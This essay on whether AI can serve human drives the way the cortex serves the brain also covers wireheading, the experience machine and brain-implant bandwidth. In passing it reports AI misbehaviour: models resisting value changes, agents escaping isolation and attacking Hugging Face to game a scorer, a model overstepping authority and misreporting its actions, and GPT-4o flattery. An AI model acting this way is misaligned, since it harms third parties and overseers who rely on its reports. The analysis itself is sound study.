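Almost everything that motivates the cortex does so, directly or through learning, because of rewards that the innate part of the brain supplies. Cocaine is an exception because it acts directly on the dopamine system without meeting any bodily need. People addicted to it may neglect food and sleep to get more.

From a user's point of view, the developer's objectives are already a rival source of reward for an AI. Another would be stable preferences of the model's own. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in "Utility Engineering", looked for these by presenting language models with pairs of outcomes and asking which they preferred. The researchers repeated the questions many times and fitted the answers to a formula in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x), a measure of how strongly the model favours it, and a spread σ(x), a measure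 of how much that varies:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Here Φ is the function that turns a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If x has a utility 1 point higher than y and both spreads are 0.7, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The formula fits badly if a model answers inconsistently, for example by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

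Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted the preferences of larger models better, and that the largest models rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the preferences were disturbing. Those inferred for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones. Larger models also tended to show stronger preferences against having their values changed in future.

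Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell challenged this in "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025), arguing that surveys of AI models' values are very sensitive to how researchers set them up. Mazeika and colleagues had made the model choose one of two options. When Khan and her co-authors also let GPT-4o decline to favour either, it usually did so, and much of its apparent ranking of nationalities disappeared. A model might also consistently choose one imaginary outcome over another without ever doing anything to bring about the one it chose.

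The criticism seems right about the lives, but it doesn't explain away all the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found across hundreds of other outcomes. The individual user doesn't produce that consistency, but developers can alter it. Mazeika and colleagues showed this by retraining a small model so that its choices came closer to those of a simulated assembly of citizens.

Models' behavior while they work on tasks is more direct evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on computers, on a set of cybersecurity problems. The research organisation METR later sent staff to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a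 company that hosts AI models and data. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway.

The investigators concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had accidentally been given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and were looking for some way to get a passing score. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, but the agents pursued a rival reward, the score that was supposed to measure it. Some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which doesn't fit the idea that each was simply after its own score. The investigators had more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and the details may change.

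Two months later, OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for related reasons. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what it had been authorised to do without checking back, and that in some of the company's tests it failed to report its actions accurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks, and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to find the balance between staying within limits and pushing through obstacles.

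That difficulty can arise even if the AI has no secret ambitions, because training that rewards persistence may produce a model that persists when its user would have wanted it to stop and ask. OpenAI did at least catch the problem before release. In November it launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model's documents follow users' directions more closely. Following directions in a document is a narrower achievement than staying within its authority as a model.

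### Senses of their own

A hungry person can't end their hunger by imagining dinner. Older brain regions such as the hypothalamus have their own detectors, so they can register whether a need has been met without relying on signals from the cortex.

People also have senses, and can see for themselves whether an AI has booked the right flight. Checking is harder when the AI has written 50,000 lines of code or rearranged a pension. People then tend to depend on the AI's own description of what it did, which is why GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports matter as much as its overstepping. The brain's detectors can also be simple because they respond to simple things such as sweetness, and people have no similar detector for whether a pension is good.

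In *Do We Still Need Scientists?*, Tomer Barak, who advises a brain research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem on AI, proposes building a better connection between people and AI. He compares people to the limbic system and AI to the cortex, and says people would still determine what matters. But he thinks a chat window is a poor link because it only passes messages. His model for a better one is the anterior cingulate cortex, which he describes as detecting conflicts between emotional and reasoned evaluations and keeping them open until they can be settled properly. An equivalent for AI would keep a lasting record of a person's values and earlier positions, compare the AI's output with that record and point out where they differ. It would also track how reliable the AI had been and slow things down when the stakes were high.

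Barak acknowledges that nobody has fully built this. Anything able to compare a pension plan with a person's values would probably have to be an AI too, and the person would then have to trust that AI. A checking AI from a different developer would still help because it might not make the same mistakes, but it wouldn't give people the independence that the hypothalamus gets from its own cells.

### What the cortex does once it has tools

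Thought alone gives people only limited control over their drives. They can reinterpret an upsetting photograph, but they can't decide to stop needing water or to find sugar bitter. For most of human history this limit protected the drives from the cortex, but inventions have since weakened that protection.

Artificial sweeteners, a small example, trigger the brainstem's response to sweetness while supplying almost none of the energy that sweetness used to indicate. A much larger example is contraception, which lets people satisfy sexual desire without conceiving, even though the desire evolved because animals that had it left more offspring. The United Nations estimated that 874 million women of reproductive age were using modern contraceptive methods in 2021.

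Sex without any wish for children was also Musk's main example of the cortex serving the limbic system. The cortex does serve the drive in this case, but in a way that defeats the function the drive evolved for. An AI could serve a person in the same way. If people's ratings are used to teach it which answers are good, it may earn high ratings through flattery without giving better answers. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and traced the problem partly to new training that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

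GLP-1 drugs go further by changing the drive. Semaglutide, sold for weight loss as Wegovy, imitates a hormone that the gut releases after meals, and reduces appetite partly by acting on the hypothalamus and brainstem. John Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave 30 people with obesity the drug for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. On a test day when they could eat as much as they liked, participants took in 24 per cent less energy after semaglutide than after the placebo. They also reported less hunger and fewer cravings, and had a weaker preference for fatty food.

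Over longer periods the effect on weight is large. John Wilding and colleagues (2021) followed 1,961 adults for 68 weeks, all of whom also received advice on diet and exercise. Those on semaglutide lost an average of 14.9 per cent of their body weight, compared with 2.4 per cent on placebo. Tirzepatide, which also imitates a second gut hormone, had a larger effect in a trial by Ania Jastreboff and colleagues (2022). People on the highest dose lost an average of 20.9 per cent in 72 weeks, compared with 3.1 per cent on placebo. In a KFF poll in May 2024, about one in eight American adults said they had ever taken a GLP-1 drug, whether for diabetes, weight loss or another condition.

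Byrnes could reply that the cortex is still serving the older regions in these people, because they take the drug to satisfy other innate drives, such as a wish to avoid pain or to be attractive. That may be true, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a heart attack in twenty years' time, and reasoning about such things decided which drive would be turned down. The cortex's control over that drive is also incomplete. Wilding and colleagues (2022) followed 327 of the participants for a year after treatment ended, and those who had been on semaglutide regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

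So the cortex seemed to serve appetite partly because it lacked the means to change it. Once people could change their appetites, many did. A highly intelligent AI might become able to change human wants much sooner than the cortex did, through drugs, implants or conversation, and some ways of training it would give it an incentive to do so.

### Intelligence without aims of its own

An AI joined to a person would therefore meet few of the five conditions, and the AI that people use now meets none of them fully. So the brain does not support the hope that Musk drew from it in 2019. But an AI could still serve people for other reasons, for instance because its makers had succeeded in giving it that goal.

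The orthogonality thesis leaves room for an intelligent AI to serve a person's goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the thesis in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), where he argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and "final goals" to mean the things an agent wants for their own sake. He allowed for some exceptions, since a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal.

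The thesis resembles Hume's view that reason alone does not supply goals, though Bostrom said it doesn't depend on Hume being right. Byrnes supports it more concretely by noting that the same learning program becomes good at chess or Go depending on which game it is rewarded for. He also points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand others very well while apparently lacking some of the usual social instincts. If he is right, understanding people does not automatically lead to kindness.

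On this view, a superintelligence could coherently want only to help people, or only to increase a company's bank balance, which is another of Byrnes's examples. He also considers an AI with an innate drive to do whatever its human supervisor wants, and adds that nobody knows how to build one. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones companies are likely to produce.

Even an AI with the right final goal would have other aims as means to it. Bostrom argued in the same paper that most final goals give an agent reason to stay in existence and gather resources. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, often makes the same point. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him as predicting that smart AI systems will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more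 control. An AI devoted to serving people would have both, since it can't help anyone once it is switched off. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, argues that very capable agents will need autonomy and motivation of their own even if their only purpose is to serve human needs, and that these will inevitably make them capable of dangerous behaviour. That is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, because an AI with plenty of initiative might still put people first. But it suggests that a superintelligence with no will except what people supply, roughly what Musk described, may not be practical to build.

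### A layer accountable to people

A proposal published online in 2026 builds on Barak's post and uses the brain as a design to copy. In it, AI is a new layer of cognition, and the task of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend) is to keep that layer accountable to the motivations and emotions of the people it serves.

According to the proposal, obedience would not be enough, because an obedient AI can satisfy an instruction technically while violating its spirit, or do work whose results the person can't judge. The proposed alternative is "structural accountability", in which signals about human values shape the AI's reasoning from the beginning rather than only filtering its output at the end. This is modeled on the role of Damasio's somatic markers in forming plans. On this view, current AI's values are likely to be brittle because they are added late in training.

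The proposal describes the brain more carefully than Musk does, and acknowledges that dividing it into limbic and cortical parts is a simplification. But it doesn't solve the hard problems of how to get human values into every step of an AI's reasoning and whose values those would be. Its clinical evidence also applies only loosely to AI, because Damasio's patients became bad at running their own lives, whereas the worry about AI is that it might be very good at pursuing the wrong goals.

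According to one published reply, evolution dealt with the problem of keeping the cortex in the service of older brain regions by putting both in the same body, so that neither could live without the other. A superintelligent AI would be a separate system and might be able to run a civilisation without humans. The reply adds that giving an AI a separate part to supply its desires, as Byrnes's picture of the brain might suggest, probably wouldn't help, because somebody would still have to make sure that part supplied the right desires.

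The reply is very strong against Musk's hope that the layers will get along because they do in the brain. It is weaker against the proposal, which recommends accountability but doesn't predict that it will come about by itself. Still, in every example of successful accountability that the proposal takes from the brain, the parts involved belong to one person.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Hinton's analogy avoids this difficulty because it involves two bodies. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

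Musk had used the limbic system and the cortex as such a case six years earlier, but Hinton's example of a mother and her baby suits ordinary AI better. After birth, a mother can survive without her baby. She has had a life of her own, learned most of what she knows from other people, and has many other sources of reward. She meets almost none of the conditions on the list, yet she usually looks after the child, so those conditions can't all be necessary for a stronger party to serve a weaker one.

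An AI's care for people would need a source. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that evolution had put enormous effort into maternal instincts, and that a mother can't tolerate the sound of her baby crying. ABC 17 News reports that he also mentioned social pressure on mothers. The cry affects the mother because she already has a motive to respond to it, and it has no such effect on a crocodile. Evolution could produce that motive because a baby carries its mother's genes, which gives them a kind of shared interest that no AI has with its users. Even a mother's care is conditional. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy described how mothers in many societies have abandoned newborns when they lacked the food or help to raise them.

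Nobody has shown how to build maternal instincts into a machine. Hinton acknowledged this in 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*), and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) still describes the approach as theoretical, with no demonstrated technique. Others are pursuing similar ideas. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* uses human social instincts as the starting point for an AI's motivations, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tries to teach a neural network to care, on the principle that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother.

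Like Musk's house cat, the baby has limited control. It can let its mother know that something is wrong, but she works out what, and she decides when it goes to bed. Hinton seems comfortable with this. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* describes one of his slides, on which the AI wants people to be happy and to realise their "full but rather limited potential". Babies normally grow up and run their own lives, but in Hinton's version humans always remain less capable than the AI.

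For this arrangement to last, it would have to survive the AI's ability to change itself. Hinton argues that most AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. A mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to it, but millions of people have chosen to weaken their appetite for food because it conflicted with other things they wanted more. Hinton's argument therefore works only if care for people outranks everything else the AI wants, and he has said that AI must care more about people than about itself. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* requires that care come before the machine's own reward, so that violating this requirement never becomes worthwhile, however valuable the machine's other goals become.

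## Which goals a person would supply: drives, preferences or considered values

If Musk's benign scenario comes true and an AI tries to make the human limbic system happy, it would still have to decide what "happy" means. The word could mean that a person's urges have subsided, that they feel pleasure, or that their life is going well, and an AI that aimed at one of these could miss the other two.

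People also have more than one kind of goal. Drives are bodily urges such as hunger. Preferences are rankings of options, which show in a person's choices. Considered values are aims that a person endorses on reflection. Helen, a hospital pharmacist, has all three. By late afternoon she craves crisps. In a restaurant she prefers lasagne to lentil soup, but after reading about farming she has concluded that she ought to give up meat. At work she enjoys her manager's praise, and she prefers her job to a better-paid one because the commute is shorter, but she thinks the purpose of her career is to help patients. On a quiet evening she feels lonely. She would rather message an old friend who is ill than spend three hours on a train to see him, though she wants to be the sort of friend who visits.

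An AI that served Helen's drives would keep supplying her with crisps, praise her constantly and fill her evenings with company, perhaps by talking to her itself. If it served her preferences, it would order the lasagne and help her write the message. If it served her considered values, it would find a meatless recipe she enjoyed and book the train. Nearly all of Musk's examples were drives.

### Wanting and liking

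Even within a single drive, the urge to get something and the pleasure of having it can occur separately. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, uses "wanting", in quotation marks, for the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on a person or animal. This pull depends on dopamine and can be unconscious. He distinguishes it from "liking", the immediate pleasure of a reward, and from desire in the ordinary sense, such as Helen's wish to eat less meat.

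The distinction between wanting and liking came from an unexpected experimental result. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that most researchers in the 1980s thought dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge measured pleasure in rats by their facial expressions, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. He expected rats without dopamine to stop licking their lips. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant areas never ate or drank on their own, but they still licked their lips as usual when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. Boosting the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without showing any more sign of enjoying it. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, can be apathetic about milkshakes and still give their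 taste normal ratings.

People can also work for something they can't feel. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for an infusion of salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to notice. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying each equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Robinson and Berridge think this separation explains much of addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to anything associated with the drug, and this can last for years after they stop. Their "wanting" grows while their pleasure stays the same or declines. They may then sincerely wish to quit, expect little enjoyment from the next dose and still feel driven to take it. Only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted.

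Not all neuroscientists accept such a sharp division between wanting and liking. Rolls holds that whatever marks something as a reward in the brain accounts both for the effort to get it and for the feeling on getting it, so evolution would need only one mechanism. That is a good reason to expect the two to go together in ordinary life, as they mostly do, but a weaker reason to expect them to stay together when a drug alters brain activity. The brain chemistry is also more complicated than "dopamine for wanting, something else for liking". In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, volunteers rated how much they wanted and liked everyday items such as candles and batteries, and a drug that blocks opioid receptors lowered their ratings of wanting. But these considered ratings may reflect desire in the ordinary sense more than the pull that Berridge studies.

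### Rats that pressed a lever for current

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) is the classic demonstration of how strong a motivational signal can become. It reported that rats would work when their only reward was a small electric current in the brain. James Olds and Peter Milner found this by accident at McGill University. They were aiming an electrode at an area involved in sleep but missed, and the rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received the current.

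They then let rats deliver the current themselves. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the design. Each rat had an electrode in one part of its brain and spent two days in a box with a large lever. Pressing the lever switched on the current for three hours a day and did nothing for another 30 minutes. The researchers divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once.

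The results depended on where the electrode was. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* gives figures for 15 rats. The four with electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus, responded in 75 to 92 per cent of the intervals when the lever worked and in 6 to 21 per cent when it didn't. Rats with electrodes at some other sites never pressed for the current, which suggests that it was unpleasant.

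Rats could press faster than these percentages show, because one press per interval was enough for a full score. HedWeb's *James Olds* includes an extract from Olds's 1956 account, in which the first rat in the lever box pressed about once every five seconds, or roughly 700 times an hour. When the experimenter cut the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports much higher rates in later experiments. Rats pressed an unrewarded pedal about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus, they often reached 5,000 presses an hour, and at one site in the midbrain as many as 7,000. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same speed. Stimulating the septal area, the most successful site in 1954, had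 a milder effect. One rat pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or all 24, so it seemed to have had enough, while rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus showed no such limit.

Some of Olds's colleagues suspected that the current just excited a large animal in a small box, where almost any movement would hit the pedal. According to Caltech's *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds's later account, he answered them by putting rats in a maze. A full day after their last stimulation, the rats ran to the electrode's switch without a wrong turn. Rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach the pedal, and put up with four times as much pain as hungry rats did for food. In another test, rats had 45 minutes a day to eat, just enough to stay healthy. When Olds's group gave them a second pedal for brain stimulation, they almost stopped eating, and would have starved if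 the experimenters hadn't stepped in.

Olds called the sites pleasure centres, but fast pressing is also what "wanting" without much "liking" would look like, and a rat can't say which it feels. Surgeons later gave some human patients similar electrodes, and those patients could at least describe the result. One finding in *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) favours "wanting": every rat that began eating when the current came on would also press at a high rate to get it. If the current had felt like the contentment of a full stomach, the rats would probably have eaten less. The starving rats matter in either case, because they were pressing themselves to death even if they enjoyed every press.

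### Wireheading and the experience machine

In writing about AI, wireheading means satisfying a signal instead of what the signal stands for. A rat's reward signal normally stands, roughly, for food, water and mates. The current acts like a large *r* in the formula for reward prediction error, and arrives whether or not the rat has eaten. An AI could do the same to Helen. If its only aim were to maximise the reward signals in her brain, an electrode would work faster and more reliably than cooking, promotions or friends.

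Olds didn't expect people to stimulate their own brains as his rats had. A friend of his was writing a novel in which two lovers with wired brains offer to exchange pushbuttons, and Olds thought the idea "a good joke" but no danger. He argued that few people would let anyone drill into their heads, and that probes left in the brain long-term cause scars that can lead to epilepsy. Neuralink is working to remove these obstacles. Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the company would begin with patients who have damaged neurons, and could consider augmentation more widely once thousands of people had used the device for years with minimal risk.

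A machine might supply real pleasure without compulsion or starvation. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined one in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His experience machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would believe it was all really happening. Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and concluded that people care not only how their lives feel from the inside but also about doing things and being a certain kind of person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* uses the name mental statism for the view he was attacking, that a person's well-being depends only on their mental states.

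If Nozick is right, an AI could fully satisfy Helen's limbic system and still fail her. She wanted her ill friend to have a visitor, and giving her a vivid experience of visiting him would leave him alone in his flat.

But people may refuse the experience machine because they prefer whatever situation they are already in. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, then asked whether they would like to unplug. If contact with reality were what mattered, most should have left. Among the 24 students who were told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. So did 87 per cent of those told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and half of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard attributed these results to status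 quo bias, the tendency to prefer one's current situation. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) repeats the challenge and adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to separate these influences by rewriting the scenario step by step. Removing distracting details from Nozick's version changed the share of people choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger's choice instead of one's own changed it by a further 12 points, and neutralising the status quo by another 12. So attachment to one's current life explains part of the reluctance, but less than half of the 40-point shift.

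The philosopher Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's students would also lose the relationships they knew if they unplugged, so they weren't choosing only between pleasure and reality. This criticism is fair and helps Nozick a little, because someone who stays in the machine to keep their friends isn't obviously choosing pleasure. The surveys weaken the claim that people value reality for its own sake, but they don't show that pleasure is all anyone wants. They also suggest that preferences are a poor guide for an AI. If people tend to prefer the situation they are in, an AI that moved Helen into a new life could afterwards cite her wish to stay there as justification.

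### Fridman's objection

Right after Musk described his benign scenario, Fridman raised the possibility of higher goals. He said that human will involves more than the limbic system, starting with the desire for power. Musk replied that he thought this was limbic too. Fridman then said that people also have a cooperative desire to relieve the suffering in the world. Musk answered, "Not everybody does," but allowed that some do. Finally, Fridman said that people in groups form a collective intelligence with a more complex will than that of its individual members, and that this might make an interesting objective for an AI.

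Musk agreed, saying on the Lex Fridman Podcast that there are "fairly cerebral, or higher level goals". He gave as an example his own interest in the meaning of life and the nature of the universe, and hoped the AI would share this interest.

That concession weakens the analogy considerably. If some of the goals worth serving are cerebral, the cortex does more than serve the limbic system, and "limbic" no longer describes what people would supply. Musk's example weakens it further, because an AI that already has the goal of understanding the universe doesn't need a human to supply it. Fridman's example has a different problem: a group's will comes out of argument, voting and institutions, so no single person's brain contains it, and an AI joined to Helen would have access to only one voter.

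### The choice between drives and values

Musk's suggestion faces a dilemma. If people supply only drives, their role is fairly secure, because nobody else can feel Helen's hunger for her or prove her wrong about whether she is lonely. But Olds's rats and people with addictions show how badly a life can go when everything serves a strong drive. An AI told to satisfy Helen's drives only as far as is good for her would need some idea of what is good for her, and her drives can't supply that.

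If people supply considered values instead, the goals are much more worth serving. But Helen reached her view about meat by reading, comparing cases and noticing that her habits didn't fit her beliefs, and by assumption a superintelligence does all of this better. It might find a mistake in her reasoning, or work out what she would conclude after another ten years of thought, so it is unclear why it should wait for her conclusion. Preferences have the same problem, because they come from a mix of drives and reasoning. Helen prefers messaging her friend to visiting him partly because the sofa is comfortable and partly because she thinks, perhaps wrongly, that he is too tired for company.

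How much this threatens the human role depends on whether reasoning can discover what is worth living for. If it can, a better reasoner should be better at discovering it. Hume would say that it can't, and that Helen's argument about meat began with a sympathy for animals that no argument gave her. On his view, the AI would have to start from her concerns, but it could do all the remaining work itself, including deciding which concerns should give way when they conflict, so Helen would have no guarantee of the final say.

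One reply is that Helen has the right to decide even if she reasons badly. A cardiologist knows far more than Helen does about Helen's heart, and may even be wiser about how to live, but has to ask her before operating. English law lets a competent adult refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person with tolerable common sense should plan their own life, because it is theirs, even if somebody else could design a better one. Skill doesn't give the cardiologist the right to decide for Helen, and there is no obvious reason why a thousand times more skill would.

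The reply must also hold in harder cases. If Helen's choice rests on a factual error, such as a belief that a certain diet prevents cancer, the AI should correct her, but it can still leave the decision to her. It is harder to say what standing requires if she is addicted and seeks something she doesn't endorse, because philosophers disagree about which desires are then her own. Even then, a doctor who overrides her usually appeals to what she wants or would want when well, and doesn't claim a right to choose her purposes.

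The reply is harder to defend for the goals that Fridman and Musk ended on. Helen has the right to decide whether to spend her life in a hospital pharmacy, but no comparable right to decide how much suffering there should be in the world or what humanity should find out about the universe, because those questions concern everybody. Authority to decide them would have to come from something like a vote, which would give Helen only a very small share of it.

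Standing also gives Helen a right, whereas Fridman had asked what use humans would be. Her right would give her a use only if part of what makes her life good is that she chose it. In that case, an AI that picked the ideal career for her would leave out her own choice, which no increase in its intelligence could supply. But she would have to make the choice herself, not merely approve what the AI proposed.

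## Who decides when the person sets the goal and the AI does the rest

Helen can make a choice herself and still determine very little of what follows from it. Suppose her AI is entirely obedient and her goals stay fixed. She tells it what she wants, and it plans and does the rest.

Musk thinks the weak point in this arrangement is how slowly people speak and type. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that even a benign AI would get bored waiting for a person to produce a few words. If the AI can communicate at terabits per second and the person at bits per second, he said, "it's like talking to a tree". Neuralink's long-term aim is to improve the symbiosis between people and AI by speeding up this communication. Musk presumably hopes that a faster link would also align AI more closely with human will, given his earlier remarks about connecting the two.

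### How fast people can express a choice

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten such answers can pick out one option from about a thousand, and twenty can pick out one from about a million. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second, with about five characters in each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives:

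2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The figures for other activities are similar. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded look at it first, and one record holder took in about 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's estimates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising strings of 0s and 1s to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is a rough figure. But a factor of five hardly matters when the light-sensitive cells of a single eye can transmit more than a billion bits per second.

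Many people feel that their inner life is much richer than what they can say or type. Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". In their view, a person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and mistakes this for having them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes it had, so they suggest that he use a telephone instead.

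Some critics think the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that just describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, if 14 groups of joints can each be in ten positions and the description is updated ten times a second. These signals would matter a great deal to someone controlling a robotic body, but they matter much less here, because an AI can learn nothing about what Helen wants from the adjustments that keep her upright.

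*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) raises a more relevant objection, pointing out that all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies. They can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head that an implant might one day reach. The cube solvers are some evidence against such a stream, since they take in the pattern no faster than they later turn the pieces, so their fingers don't seem to be what limits them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, quoted by Scientific American, suspects that the limit lies in conscious thought itself and that engineering may never overcome it.

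Implants have reached roughly the speed of natural behaviour. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a trial participant had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, up from the company's previous record of 10.39. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured ordinary mouse use at about 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second. But Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting, and that Neuralink's figure comes from its own technical publication. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reviewed 112 implant studies and found that only nine reported an information transfer rate.

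Speech implants are at a similar stage. Later in October, Neuralink reported that a participant with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, had produced 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8 per cent of them wrong. By Zheng and Meister's method, that is about 6 bits per second. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, notes that Neuralink has published no full paper, and that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words a minute in 2023. Slower progress may matter more to patients. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, describes a patient who has used a speech implant independently every day for two years.

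In 2024 Musk guessed that Neuralink might reach a megabit per second within five years, about 100,000 times Zheng and Meister's figure. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) quotes his prediction from October 2026 that output through the implant will vastly exceed the fastest speech or typing "in a few years". Paradromics' *Think Fast* already claims over 200 bits per second for the company's device. But that benchmark measures how much information the device can carry, and gives no reason to think that anyone could decide what to say at that speed.

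If Zheng and Meister are right that people express about 10 bits per second, Helen could express at most 576,000 bits in a sixteen-hour waking day. That is 72 kilobytes, and a photograph taken on her phone is usually dozens of times larger. An AI that communicated at a terabit per second could send the same amount in less than a millionth of a second. Helen's actual output would be lower, because nobody types all day without a break. Musk puts the average person's output over a whole day at less than one bit per second.

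### Setting a goal and judging the result

But a goal doesn't need many bits. Zheng and Meister give the example of a paralysed person who controls a robotic exoskeleton by saying "Siri: sip beer". The instruction takes about a second, and the machine works out how to move the arm, grip the glass and tilt it. Jiang explains that short instructions can work well because the speaker and the listener already share a language, a history and a situation, so a few words need only indicate what should change.

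Judging what the AI does in response can take far more bits. Suppose Helen becomes mayor of her town, and her AI sends her a 60,000-word plan for it. Counted the same way, the plan contains about 300,000 bits. Zheng and Meister put reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, so it would take her two to three hours just to read it. She would need longer still to find out whether its figures were correct or what it had left out, and the AI could write a hundred such plans in a morning.

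If Helen then approves the plan, she adds one bit to the 300,000. That bit may be very important, since a refusal would stop everything. A count of bits measures how much a person specifies, and a person who specifies almost nothing can still hold a veto. But she can use the veto well only if she understands the plan, and sending her thoughts to the AI faster would not help her understand it.

A faster link might not produce better instructions. Musk himself told Fridman that squeezing a complicated idea into a few words may be useful, because it forces people to work out what matters most. He expects that a faster link would make people more verbose, much as software became bloated once computers had plenty of memory.

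A faster link would also carry information about Helen that she didn't mean to send. According to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, Neuralink has collected more than 50,000 hours of neural data from its participants, over 9,000 of them from the first participant. It uses the recordings to improve how its software interprets brain activity. Jiang compares a high-bandwidth implant to a side-channel probe, a computer-security term for a device that extracts secrets indirectly, for instance by measuring a chip's power use. Such an implant could pick up tiredness, a shift of attention, or a word Helen was about to say but suppressed. In September 2026 Paradromics said it had identified distinct patterns of activity in its first participant, both for speech she attempted and for speech she only imagined.

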